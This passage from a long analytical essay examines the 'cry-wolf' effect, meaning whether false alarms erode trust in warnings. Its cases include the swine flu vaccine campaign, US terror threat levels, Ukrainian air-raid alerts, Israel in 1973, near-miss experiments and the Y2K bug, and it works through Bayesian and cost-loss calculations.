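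These figures make it likely that the events of 2009 damaged confidence in vaccination in France, but they do not show that overestimating the danger caused the damage. Verger and colleagues list the belief that the threat had been exaggerated as only one possible cause, along with the size and organisation of the campaign, the initial exclusion of family doctors, alleged conflicts of interest, and fears that manufacturers had rushed the vaccine. Scientists were also publicly debating how well seasonal flu vaccines work, which could have kept uptake low for years afterwards. Vaccination fell among at-risk groups in the Netherlands, Spain and Canada over overlapping periods, so some of the French decline may be part of a wider trend.

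### From swine flu to COVID-19

The strongest evidence that the 2009 swine flu pandemic affected behaviour during COVID-19 concerns the harm done by the swine flu vaccine. In *Adverse Health Events and Vaccine Hesitancy*, Miltner and Riberth used Swedish national registers to compare people who developed narcolepsy after that vaccine with similar people who had it and stayed well. Narcolepsy might itself affect whether someone gets vaccinated, so they subtracted the corresponding gap in COVID-19 vaccination for people who had developed narcolepsy before 2009. Those whose narcolepsy followed the swine flu vaccine were 40 percentage points less likely to have a COVID-19 vaccine more than ten years later, and their close relatives were 10 points less likely.

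This comparison can't detect a cry-wolf effect. Everyone in it lived through the same warnings and the same mild pandemic, so any general loss of trust would have affected both groups and largely cancelled out. It does show that the lesson people drew from a serious reaction was mostly limited to vaccines. A reaction to another vaccine reduced later COVID-19 vaccination by 7.5 points, while a reaction to some other kind of drug reduced it by only 0.6.

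The narcolepsy cases must have had a tiny direct effect on Sweden's vaccination rate, because they affected at most a few hundred vaccinated people. News coverage could have spread the fear much further. In a poll that Medical Xpress (2020) reported shortly before the first COVID-19 vaccines were available, 26% of Swedes did not plan to be vaccinated and another 28% were undecided. Of those opposed, 87% feared unknown side effects. The article connects this to the narcolepsy cases, but people in any country might have had the same worry about a new vaccine. In Finland, which also used Pandemrix widely, many of the parents interviewed for *Why do parents refuse childhood vaccination?* did name the swine flu vaccine's side effects as a reason for their distrust.

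Nair and Wales (2022), in *Seasonal and 2009 Pandemic H1N1 Vaccine Acceptance*, surveyed 101 adults at a clinic in New York State. Of those who said they had refused the 2009 H1N1 vaccine, 93% did not plan to have a COVID-19 vaccine either. People who distrust vaccines would probably refuse both, so this is not evidence that the 2009 pandemic influenced their decision about the COVID-19 vaccine.

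None of these studies isolates the effect of hearing an exaggerated warning in 2009. The evidence of a lasting effect is strongest for vaccine injuries, which would have reduced later vaccination even if the forecasts of severity had been accurate. Health agencies may therefore preserve more trust by monitoring a new vaccine closely and compensating people it harms than by waiting longer to warn of a pandemic.

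### Smog alerts on consecutive days

Smog alerts in Los Angeles were once frequent enough to show how people respond to repeated alerts, whereas pandemic warnings are too rare. In *Days of Haze*, Graff Zivin and Neidell (2009) studied daily attendance at outdoor attractions, including the city's zoo. Attendance fell when the authorities issued an alert, but if they issued another the next day, the response largely disappeared.

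This is a test of warning fatigue, not of the cry-wolf effect, and the result resembles the weak response to the second day of wildfire alerts in Chile. But the visitors may not have grown tired of the messages. A family can easily put off a trip to the zoo from Saturday to Sunday, but putting it off again may mean missing it altogether. In the cost-loss model, C has gone up while the danger is the same, so some people who trust the second alert completely will still go out. Graff Zivin and Neidell favour this kind of explanation. If it is correct, sending fewer alerts would not make people more willing to stay indoors on the second day of a smoggy weekend.

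Heat alerts raise the same difficulty, because hot days tend to come in runs and people find it harder to keep putting off work or errands. Notices telling households to boil their tap water would allow a more direct test of the cry-wolf effect. Utilities often issue them as a precaution, and laboratory tests soon show whether the water was contaminated. Researchers could take households that had received the same number of notices but different numbers of false alarms, and compare how many boiled their water after the next notice.

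## Security alerts and intelligence warnings

People who hear a terrorism warning may never learn whether anyone was planning an attack, whereas a household that boils its tap water soon learns whether the water was contaminated. Governments keep most of the evidence secret, and terrorists who hear the warning can wait or pick another target. Many terrorism warnings also give no place or time, so nobody can say for certain which were false alarms, but people can still lose trust in the warnings.

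### A threat level for a whole country

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels of terrorist risk: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Shapiro and Cohen trace its decline in *Color Bind* (2007). The designers expected agencies and local officials to spend the first year deciding what to do at each level, but they had more urgent work and never wrote the plans.

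The US threat level changed little, and by mid-2007 it had never dropped below yellow. It had risen to orange eight times, sometimes only for particular industries or cities, and to red once, for flights from Britain after police there broke up a plot. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by the US Congress's auditors, dates the first five orange alerts, which covered a total of 98 days in a little over two years.

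One reason is that the presidential directive behind the system never defined a "high" or "severe" risk, and officials told the auditors that their decisions were inherently subjective. It was also easier to raise the level than to lower it. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 complained that the system had no proper procedure for lowering the level, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). An official who lowered it just before an attack would presumably have taken much of the blame.

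The alerts also gave people little to act on. The May 2003 alert listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, trains, bridges, tunnels and banks as possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. During the alert over the following Christmas, officials advised people to travel as planned. GAO surveyed federal agencies, states and territories about the three orange alerts that began between March and December 2003. Those that replied had generally received no specific information about the threat or guidance on what to do, and many had first heard from the news that the alert level had changed.

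In polls from around 2003 that Shapiro and Cohen collected, 73% of Americans could name the current alert level and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of it. By August 2004, about 40% believed that the level was raised at least partly for political reasons. They had some grounds for suspicion, since in February 2003 the government lowered the level partly so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red. Research that Shapiro and Cohen cite found that President Bush's approval rating rose by almost three percentage points after major terrorism warnings, though this does not show that anyone timed the warnings for that purpose.

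Local officials seem to have responded less to later alerts. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert but then stopped because the alerts lacked detail. Most federal agencies in GAO's survey also spent less per day on extra security in the December 2003 alert than in the one that began in March. Some of these agencies said they had tightened their normal security in the meantime and so had less to add, which means that what looks like a cry-wolf effect may partly have another cause. The evidence from cities and states is mostly anecdotal.

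It is hard to blame the loss of trust on false alarms because the warnings had many other problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* (2005) describes inconsistent messages and an apparent lack of coordination within the government. Many people also doubted the motives of those who issued the warnings, as they did in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and more accurate alerts would not necessarily have reassured them.

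### How much an alert should change people's minds

Shapiro and Cohen use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out when people should act on a terrorism alert:

P(attack, given an alert) = P(alert, given an attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alert).

Suppose that terrorists attack in 1% of months, and that the government issues an alert before 80% of attacks and in 5% of the months without one. The probability of an attack during an alert is then

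(0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 14%.

If people come to think that the government issues alerts in 10% of the months without an attack, this figure falls to about 7%. Each alert that isn't followed by an attack or arrest raises their estimate of this false-alarm rate. Shapiro and Cohen therefore expect trust in such a system to decline over time, unless officials can convince people that some of the alerts prevented attacks.

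Even a trusted alert is of little use to any one target if it covers the whole country. With 100 equally likely targets, a 14% chance of an attack is a 0.14% chance for each. In the example, restoring people's trust only doubles that figure, whereas narrowing the alert to ten targets multiplies it by ten. But a more specific alert can reveal a secret source, and the owners of places it leaves out may relax just as terrorists start looking for an easier target. Shapiro and Cohen preferred to build trust by having the federal government agree in advance with states and companies on what each would do at each alert level.

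The 2009 task force found that the system had worked reasonably well for emergency services but poorly for the public. Its members saw public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst (*Task force proposes new three-level alert system*, Government Executive, 2009). Shapiro and Cohen, however, had written that the police all but ignored the system by late 2004. The accounts may differ because they describe different periods, as later alerts concerned particular industries instead of the whole country. The task force also included police chiefs, governors and mayors, who had worked with the system and may have judged it more kindly.

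In 2011 the government replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had only two levels, according to Mayer's *Back to the future on security alerts* (2015). The new system went to the other extreme and had issued no alerts by May 2015, according to Grossman's *The Problem of Warning* (2015). After the United States joined Israel's conflict with Iran in June 2025, the government issued a bulletin that warned of a heightened threat but stated that there were no specific credible threats. The bulletin had a fixed expiry date in September, according to Iowa Homeland Security's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin Amid Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025), so the warning would end without officials having to decide to lower it.

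A lack of warnings can also damage trust. By 1 March 2026, the second day of a larger American and Israeli operation against Iran, the system had issued no new warning. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article, argued that the absence of a warning undermined public confidence. According to a notice on the system's website, nobody was actively managing it because federal funding had lapsed. A service that seldom issues warnings has few false alarms, but the public can't easily tell whether a lack of warnings means the country is safe.

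### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Air-raid alerts are much more specific, and people can often tell whether an attack followed. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian companies and the government developed a phone app that sounds an alarm when an alert begins in the user's region. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak used location data from 17 million devices, about 60% of the country's total, to see what people did during 3,256 alerts between March and September 2022 (*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, 2023).

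For each alert, researchers measured how far devices moved in every minute from ten minutes before it to thirty minutes after. Movement was steady beforehand and rose sharply once the alert began, which is good evidence that people were responding to the alert itself. But the response was much weaker from July to September than in the spring. The researchers tested several explanations for this decline.

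| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People went down to nearby basements instead of running to shelters | Did devices drop in altitude after an alert? | Yes in March and April, but hardly at all by late summer |
| People sheltered at home, behind two walls | Did people who were away from home or on the move keep responding? | No, their response fell about as much |
| People had learned that many alerts were false | Did the response hold up better where fewer recent alerts had been false? | No, it fell about as much |
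| People had tired of alerts | Did the response fall more where people had recently spent longer under alert? | Yes |

Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue was the main cause. They tested false alarms separately and found no sign that these explained the decline. They could not separate fatigue from habituation to danger, and they treat the two as one mechanism. Someone who is tired of sirens and someone who no longer fears missiles both stay where they are, so their phone data look the same. Sending fewer alerts might help the first person but not the second.

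The test of false alarms was also fairly coarse. It divided places into those above and below the median, and people in the better half may still have had many false alarms. Alerts covered whole regions, so an alert could count as accurate because a missile landed 50 miles away, yet seem false to most of the people who had sheltered. As with the American tornado surveys, an imprecise record of people's experience could hide a small cry-wolf effect, though a large one would probably have shown up.

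People may also have had good reasons to respond less. By the summer, Russian forces had stalled or were losing ground in some regions, so an alert may have meant less danger than it had in March. Sheltering also becomes more of a burden with repetition. A typical alert lasted about an hour, and the study's figures work out at roughly one recorded casualty per alert. If a million people each spent an hour in a shelter to prevent one casualty, they would give up about 114 years in total. Many would still think that worthwhile, especially close to the front, but it is not obviously irrational for someone far away not to shelter.

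The response did save lives, according to the researchers' estimates. They measured how casualties varied with movement after alerts early in the war, and used this to calculate what would have happened if nobody had moved. They estimate that alerts prevented 1,617 casualties, or 1,269 if people would have taken some shelter without them. They describe these as 45% and 35% of casualties, but the percentages are relative to the casualties that did occur. As a share of all those that would have occurred without the alerts, they are

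0.45 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 31% and 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 26%.

A further 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties might not have happened if people had kept responding as they did in the spring. All of these figures assume that moving itself kept people safe. If people in safer places also found it easier to move, the alerts prevented fewer casualties than estimated.

People's response to alerts sometimes recovered. Around public holidays such as Independence Day, the government issued additional nationwide warnings based on credible intelligence about Russian plans, and on those days people responded about 50% more strongly to ordinary alerts (or nearly twice as strongly, according to another part of the paper). People close to the front also responded about twice as strongly as people 275 kilometres farther away, even within the same alert region. Van Dijcke and colleagues infer that more vivid messages about the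 danger could restore some of the lost response. However, the holiday warnings may have worked because they contained real news about the danger, and weekly warnings would probably lose their effect too.

### Alerts sent by mistake

Some false alarms result from mistakes in issuing alerts rather than uncertainty about the danger. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a ballistic missile warning to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it. *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires*, by Rozdilsky and Baldasaro, describes two similar errors. On 12 January 2020, a duty officer in Ontario mistakenly alerted millions of people around Toronto to an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station. The correction came 108 minutes later. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles fires, an evacuation warning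 meant for one area went to the phones of 10 million people across the county. Officials told people to disregard it 22 minutes later, but the warning reportedly kept going out because of a technical fault.

Los Angeles County called its error a serious breach of public trust, and Rozdilsky and Baldasaro list lost credibility and alert fatigue among the harms of such errors. They do not measure either harm, so their article is better evidence that agencies fear losing public trust than that they have lost it.

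Mistaken alerts might do less damage than other false alarms because the agency admits and explains the error. Someone who learns that an employee made a mistake has no reason to doubt the military's ability to detect missiles, but might reasonably wait a few minutes for a correction next time, which may be all the time they have to take shelter. The Los Angeles error would be a good test of this because it stopped at the county line. Researchers could compare how people on either side responded to the next fire, or how many had switched off emergency alerts.

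### Israel in 1973

Intelligence agencies warn a handful of leaders who know them personally, can question them and can ask to see the evidence. The students in the simulated chemical plant barely showed a cry-wolf effect once they could check each alarm, but some evidence suggests that leaders don't cope as well with false alarms. The best-known evidence comes from the war that began on 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year.

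Israel depended on early warning of an attack because reservists made up 80% of its army and took at least two days to mobilise. Brookings' *Enigma*, an account of the intelligence failure before the October 1973 war, describes two warnings that year from one spy, Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser. In April, Marwan told Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin in mid-May. The army's intelligence directorate thought this very unlikely. The army still called up some reserves and moved a few units forward, but no attack came.

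In late September King Hussein of Jordan secretly flew to Israel to tell Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria's army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join in. When Meir met a small group of ministers and officials on 3 October, Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two in May. Aryeh Shalev, the directorate's head of research, reminded Meir that the directorate had been right in May. He again called the risk of war low, and she thanked him for the reassurance.

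The chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert on 5 October (Even, 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). But the government did not order a large call-up of reserves until the next morning, after Marwan had warned that the attack would come that day. The attack began at 2 p.m., and the war it started killed 2,656 Israelis.

In this account, the quiet spring did more to strengthen the people who had doubted the warning than to discredit Marwan. It should not have strengthened them much. If the sceptics had given war in May a 5% chance and the believers had given it 50%, peace was 95% likely on one view and 50% likely on the other, so the outcome favoured the sceptics by less than two to one. By October, Syria also had more than three times as many tanks near the front, so having been right in May was a poor reason for confidence.

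The false alarm cannot explain the directorate's original scepticism, because the directorate had already put the chance of an Egyptian attack across the Suez Canal close to zero at the end of 1972. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war without long-range bombers and missiles that could reach Israeli cities, a theory Israelis later called "the concept". The British surveys about swine flu likewise found disbelief before the event that might seem to have caused it. A cry-wolf effect is more plausible among the leaders who had prepared for war in the spring and did much less in early October.

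### What happened in the spring

Historians disagree about whether the spring alert was a false alarm. Most Israelis believe that Egypt and Syria were about to attack in April or May and that Israel's preparations deterred them. If they are right, the alert succeeded but looked like a false alarm, and Shalev was wrong to claim that the directorate had been right.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects that version, arguing from minutes of government and military meetings that Israel had no costly false alarm in the spring. The minutes indicate that neither the government nor the generals thought war was imminent then, and that the army called up reserves for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The arrival of Libyan and Iraqi aircraft in Egypt had just met the directorate's own condition for war, so the government told the army to prepare for a war at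 the end of the summer. On this reading, Israel's leaders had a roughly correct forecast but failed to act on it when the time came.

If the minutes are complete, the cry-wolf effect explains little of the disaster. It may still have played some part, because people respond to the past as they remember it, and Shalev could cite May in his argument in October whatever had really happened. But one remark at one meeting is weak evidence of how much it influenced anyone. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings into successes and failures, and the spring of 1973 is hard to place in either group.

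### Why leaders disbelieve warnings

The political scientist Richard Betts studied Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab–Israeli conflicts. In *Surprise Attack*, he argues that such attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to provide them. If he is right, even a warner who has never raised a false alarm can be disbelieved when the warning conflicts with what the leader already believes.

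Israel in 1973 fits this argument only in part, because much of the disbelief was inside the intelligence service. Zussia Keniezer, an analyst on the directorate's Jordan desk, told Shalev that Hussein's message meant war, and Shalev called him an alarmist. Meir relied on the generals for military judgements, so she had little chance to disbelieve a warning they had already dismissed. But the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, shared their low opinion of Arab armies, and Brookings describes leaders and analysts reinforcing one another's assumptions. They could check the warnings against reports from agents, intercepted messages and aerial photographs, but they interpreted all of it using the same theory and so saw the Egyptian build-up as an exercise, as Egypt intended.

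Cases like these can show how leaders come to disbelieve warnings, but not how common disbelief is or how often false alarms cause it. Historians study attacks that happened, and in almost every one they can find a warning that somebody ignored. To know whether leaders are too sceptical, they would also have to count the warnings that leaders were right to ignore, which leave much less of a trace.

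Leaders may also hesitate over a warning that they believe. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that an official who acts on a warning that proves false pays a visible, personal price, whereas many people share the blame for ignoring one that proves true. The cost-loss model can show what this does to a decision. Let a be the price to the official of acting needlessly, b the price of failing to act before a real attack, and p the probability of the attack. The official does better by acting only if

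p × b > (1 − p) × a, or equivalently p > a ÷ (a + b).

If b is nine times a, the official should act at any probability above 10%. If colleagues and predecessors take two-thirds of the blame, b falls to three times a and the threshold rises to 25%, even though the danger to the country is the same. The official could then trust the warner completely and still do nothing. But blame does not always spread so widely. Eli Zeira, the head of the Israeli directorate, lost his job over the 1973 failure.

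Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses the 1973 war and Pearl Harbor to argue that military planners should not count on receiving an unmistakable warning. They can instead take cheaper precautions while the evidence is still weak, as Dayan did in September 1973. After Hussein's visit, he went to see the Golan Heights, on the Syrian front, and ordered another armoured brigade there. This doubled the number of Israeli tanks facing Syria to 177, and Brookings credits it with saving the Israeli position on the Golan. Dayan thought war unlikely, but he could justify moving one brigade because it cost far less than mobilising the country.

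## How people judge whether a warning was false

Historians still disagree about whether Israel's alert in spring 1973 was a false alarm or deterred an attack. People who have just heard a siren make the same kind of judgement within hours, usually with less evidence. During practice in the simulated chemical plant, the computer told students whether each alarm had been true. Outside the laboratory, people have to decide that for themselves. When nothing happens after a warning, their trust should fall only if they decide the warning was wrong. These personal judgements may be one reason residents' beliefs about false alarms were so weakly related to the official records in the tornado and flood surveys.

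### One storm seen from three towns

A table of hits and false alarms has no category for a storm that narrowly misses. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False Alarms and Close Calls*, proposed a range of outcomes instead. A warning can match the event, overstate it or understate it, and an event that nearly happens is a close call, or near miss. People may not regard a close call as a false alarm, even if officials record it as one.

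Suppose that a county of 100,000 people has one tornado warning, and a tornado touches down in the smallest of its three towns.

| Town | Residents | What they experience | Official record | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | The tornado destroys houses | Hit | Correct warning |
| Second, 3 miles away | 20,000 | Hail and broken branches | Hit | Close call or false alarm |
| Third, 25 miles away | 75,000 | Distant thunder | Hit | False alarm |

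The official false alarm ratio for this storm is zero. If people in the second town think they had a lucky escape, the warning seems false to 75% of the county. If they think nothing happened, it seems false to 95%.

Even when every official warning is correct, most people can go without ever being hit by a tornado they were warned about. If a weather service issues ten correct warnings for the same area, and each tornado strikes an independently random 5% of residents, about 60% of them will never have been hit (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Smaller warning areas would help because fewer people would be warned about tornadoes that miss them, whereas better forecasts of whether a tornado will form would not, since every warning was already correct.

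### "It did not happen" and "it almost happened"

The people in the second town could draw two different lessons from the hail. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, have run experiments on how people interpret such near misses. They define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not, because of luck.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure, so they were judging the result and largely ignoring luck.

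In a later experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and chose whether to drive it through a dust storm or wait. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read about near misses, in which the rover had come through earlier storms. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) reports that about three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. This effect was far larger than any effect of false alarms on protective action in the tornado surveys, although the participants risked nothing of their own.

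In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), about 100 people, a mixture of MBA students and people with an interest in risk, imagined they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to insure it against floods. One group heard nothing about earlier near misses, the second heard of one the previous year, and the third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). People who had heard of near misses chose less insurance, and some chose none. People with expertise in risk analysis and natural disasters did the same, as Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports. In a second study, people who had escaped an earlier hurricane by chance were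 less willing to evacuate.

It can be reasonable to take comfort from a near miss. Suppose that you have no idea how often storms like this one end in disaster, and you treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n escapes in a row, the standard estimate of the chance of disaster next time is

1 ÷ (n + 2),

which is 50% at the start, 33% after one escape and 20% after three. If you already know the rate from long records, however, one more escape should hardly change your estimate. Participants in these experiments had statistics on the danger, so they had much less reason to feel safer.

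Dillon, in *Close encounters*, attributes the effect of a near miss to a change in how bad people think the consequences of the event would be, not to a lower estimate of its probability. If this is right, repeating the probability may have little effect on people who have just had a lucky escape. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who learned of a near miss with no damage also felt more optimistic in general, which partly explained why they took fewer precautions. Their general willingness to take risks did not change.

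The effect of a near miss depends on which details people hear. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared two kinds of near miss in three settings: hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. A "resilient" near miss looks like a disaster that did not happen, as when a storm passes and leaves every house standing. A "vulnerable" one looks like a disaster that almost happened, as when a falling tree crushes a neighbour's empty car. People took more risks after resilient near misses, but vulnerable ones counteracted this and encouraged precautions.

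It is less clear that a vulnerable near miss makes people more careful than they would be without any near miss. In the 2015 experiment, people who heard about a near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard about one with obvious harm or about no near miss at all. This suggests that stressing how close the disaster came mostly restores the caution people would otherwise lose after a lucky escape.

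All of these experiments used imagined situations, but there is some similar evidence from a real disaster, the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* reports that residents who suffered little damage in the first shock tended to expect that later threats would be limited too, despite warnings of aftershocks. But they had also learned something about their homes, since a house that survives a strong earthquake may well survive a weaker aftershock.

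The hurricanes of 1996 fit the experimental results less well. Hurricane Bertha was a near miss for South Carolina, yet most people who evacuated for it also evacuated for Hurricane Fran. Neighbours, television forecasts and an evacuation order may have influenced people facing Fran more than their memory of Bertha did. Dillon notes that researchers have not yet studied what happens when people with different kinds of near miss compare their experiences.

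### When precautions work

Sheltering from a tornado doesn't stop it from destroying houses, so people who sheltered can see afterwards that the warning was right. A precaution that prevents the damage itself may leave no evidence of the danger, and the warning then looks mistaken because people acted on it. A warner can reduce the confusion by saying beforehand what will happen if nobody acts, but it may still be hard to show afterwards that the prediction was right.

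The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the year 2000 computer bug. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. A program working out the age of someone born in 1960 might subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail. The US Commerce Department estimated that American organisations were spending about $100 billion to prevent such failures. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

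The Y2K bug was real. Programmers found and corrected date errors in working systems, and some of the errors they missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, which affect the chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It gave 154 women the wrong risk assessment before staff discovered the fault in May 2000. An error in one screening program is little evidence of whether electricity grids would have collapsed, but it does show that an unrepaired system could cause serious harm without failing dramatically at midnight.

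The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that the response to the Y2K bug was out of proportion. The main evidence comes from places that did little. Italy did far less than the United States and had no serious trouble. Only 28% of American schools had finished repairing their essential systems by September 1999, and about 1.5 million small American businesses had made no repairs at all. On 3 January, the first working day of 2000, the US Small Business Administration received about 40 calls reporting computer problems, roughly the usual number, and none was critical. Budgets and loan calculations had also included dates after 1999 for some time without many failures.

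Countries that did not repair the Y2K bug provide much better evidence of whether it was dangerous than countries that did. Suppose that, if the bug was dangerous, a country had a 90% chance of serious trouble without repairs and a 5% chance with them. If the danger was overstated, the chance was 2% either way. In a country that made repairs, a quiet New Year was then 95% likely if the bug was dangerous and 98% likely if the danger was overstated, so it is almost no evidence for either view. In a country that did nothing, those chances were 10% and 98%, so a quiet New Year is strong evidence that the danger was overstated.

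But every country had some repairs. An Italian company that bought new software from an American supplier received the corrected version at no extra cost. Countries that started late could copy methods developed elsewhere, and some depended less on computers. If these advantages reduced the chance of serious trouble from 90% to 50%, a quiet New Year there would be only about twice as likely if the sceptics were right as if the warnings were right. Schools and small firms are also a poor guide to banks, which had much older and larger programs of their own.

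There is therefore good evidence that forecasts of general collapse were exaggerated, and that many small organisations could safely have waited to see what broke. This evidence does not show that the large repairs were wasted. Under the cost-loss model, the same warning could justify repairs at a bank, which could lose a great deal if it lost track of its customers' loans, but not at a school that would only have to print a few corrected reports.

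An organisation can make an averted event easier to recognise by keeping evidence of what would have happened without action. Before repairing a system, programmers could set the clock on a copy of it to January 2000 and record what failed. Those records would be much more convincing than a claim after a quiet New Year that the repairs had worked. Vaccination campaigns can sometimes compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. The generals who ordered an alert in 1973 had no way to test what Egypt would have done without it.

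### Honest, careless and self-serving errors

Consultants and software companies earned a great deal from fixing the year 2000 bug, which made it easy for sceptics to attribute the warnings to profit. People made similar accusations against drug companies after the 2009 pandemic. Someone who believes a warning was motivated by profit has more reason to ignore the next one than someone who thinks the experts made an honest mistake.

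The reason is that a warning is useful only if it is more likely to come before a danger than at other times. Suppose that three services each issue a warning in 80% of the months when an event follows. The honest and competent one also warns in 5% of quiet months, the careless one in 20%, and the self-serving one in 80% because it profits from every warning. A warning from each then multiplies the odds of an event by

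80 ÷ 5 = 16, 80 ÷ 20 = 4 and 80 ÷ 80 = 1.

People should still take some notice of a warning service that raises false alarms through carelessness, and better checking could improve it. But people can't learn anything about the risk from a service that issues warnings to serve its own interests.

A few false alarms can make an honest service look self-serving if people forget the months without warnings. In this example, a false alarm is 16 times as likely from the self-serving service as from the honest one. Someone who at first thinks there is a 2% chance that the honest service is self-serving, and considers only the false alarms, would raise this to about 25% after the first and 84% after the second. But a quiet month without a warning is nearly five times as likely from the honest service (95% compared with 20%), so two quiet months would more than offset each false alarm. A service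 could therefore give people a good reason to trust it by publishing how often it considered a warning and decided against it.

Psychologists have found that people respond differently to incompetence and dishonesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed participants a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some participants heard that the accountant had not known the rules, others that the error was deliberate. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but a denial worked better when it was dishonesty. A good accountant can make a mistake, but people tend to take even one deliberate deception as evidence of bad character.

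The experiment concerned a job applicant, so it is only indirect evidence about warnings. It suggests that a weather service can safely admit to a poor forecast, but that an apology may backfire if the public thinks the service is admitting it exaggerated on purpose. A false denial would be dishonest, and also risky because the truth might come out later. An agency accused of bad motives would do better to release the evidence it had when it issued the warning and let outsiders examine it.

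### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

Hazard researchers have long advised agencies to explain their false alarms. John Sorensen's review *Hazard Warning Systems* (2000) concluded that false alarms do not make people less likely to respond if they understand the reason for them, and Eaves and colleagues drew much the same conclusion about the Wellington evacuation in 2026. The advice is sensible, but the direct evidence for it is weak because it comes largely from experts' interpretations of past disasters, where agencies that gave good explanations may already have been more competent and more trusted.

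Experiments have mostly not tested the effect of explaining why a particular predicted event didn't happen. The explanations that failed to restore trust in the road-salting game gave students a general rule without explaining why a particular night had stayed warm. Dillon and Tinsley came closer to this question by testing whether messages about a hazard's risk could offset the effect of a near miss, though their participants were responding to an imagined hurricane. The relief many people feel after a false alarm may make them willing to listen, but it does not help them judge whether the warning was justified.

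The mistaken missile alert in Hawaii shows that a correction may not be enough to preserve trust. Murthy and colleagues (2019), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared Twitter posts from the 38 minutes before the correction with posts from the 38 minutes after it. At first people mainly shared the alert, tried to find out whether it was true and expressed fear. After the correction, new themes included criticism and mistrust of the authorities. The correction itself may not have caused the mistrust, because people had little time to be angry while they thought a missile was coming. There was also no comparison with a similar population that received a better explanation, and the posts cannot show how anyone would respond to the next alert.

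For a convincing test, researchers would need to choose at random which households received an explanation after an actual false alarm. They could also test whether it helps to include evidence that residents can check. After the Wellington evacuation, for example, officials could point to the buoy readings showing that the predicted waves did arrive.

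## How the fear of false alarms changes what experts warn about

A warning service that expects false alarms to reduce public trust may raise its warning threshold in advance, as New Zealand's NEMA did with its 50% rule for phone alerts. The people who issue warnings may also want to protect their own reputations. A threshold chosen to preserve trust can protect more people, but one chosen to protect reputations may not, because the best threshold for an expert's reputation can differ from the safest one for the public.

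### When a higher threshold protects more people

Suppose a warning service with a low threshold detects 90 of 100 dangerous events, but its many false alarms have reduced compliance to 50%. The average resident is protected in 45 events. With a higher threshold, the service detects only 70 events, but 70% of people comply, so the average resident is protected in 49. If everybody complied in both cases, the low threshold would protect residents in 90 events, compared with 70 for the higher one.

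The choice therefore depends on how strong the cry-wolf effect is. In this example, the high threshold is better only if the additional false alarms would lower compliance below 54% (49 ÷ 90). In the telephone survey of American tornado counties, a rise of ten percentage points in the false alarm ratio multiplied the odds of acting by 0.82. At that rate, the ratio would have to rise by about 34 points to lower compliance from 70% to 54%, and the survey probably overstates the effect.

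Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added compliance to the cost-loss model. If a share q of people comply, the average cost on a day with a warning is

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L.

The service warns whenever the probability p exceeds a threshold w. In the simplest version, every forecast probability from 0% to 100% is equally common. Writing c for the cost-loss ratio, the average cost per day, as a fraction of L, is

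J = 1/2 + q × [c(1 − w) − (1 − w²)/2].

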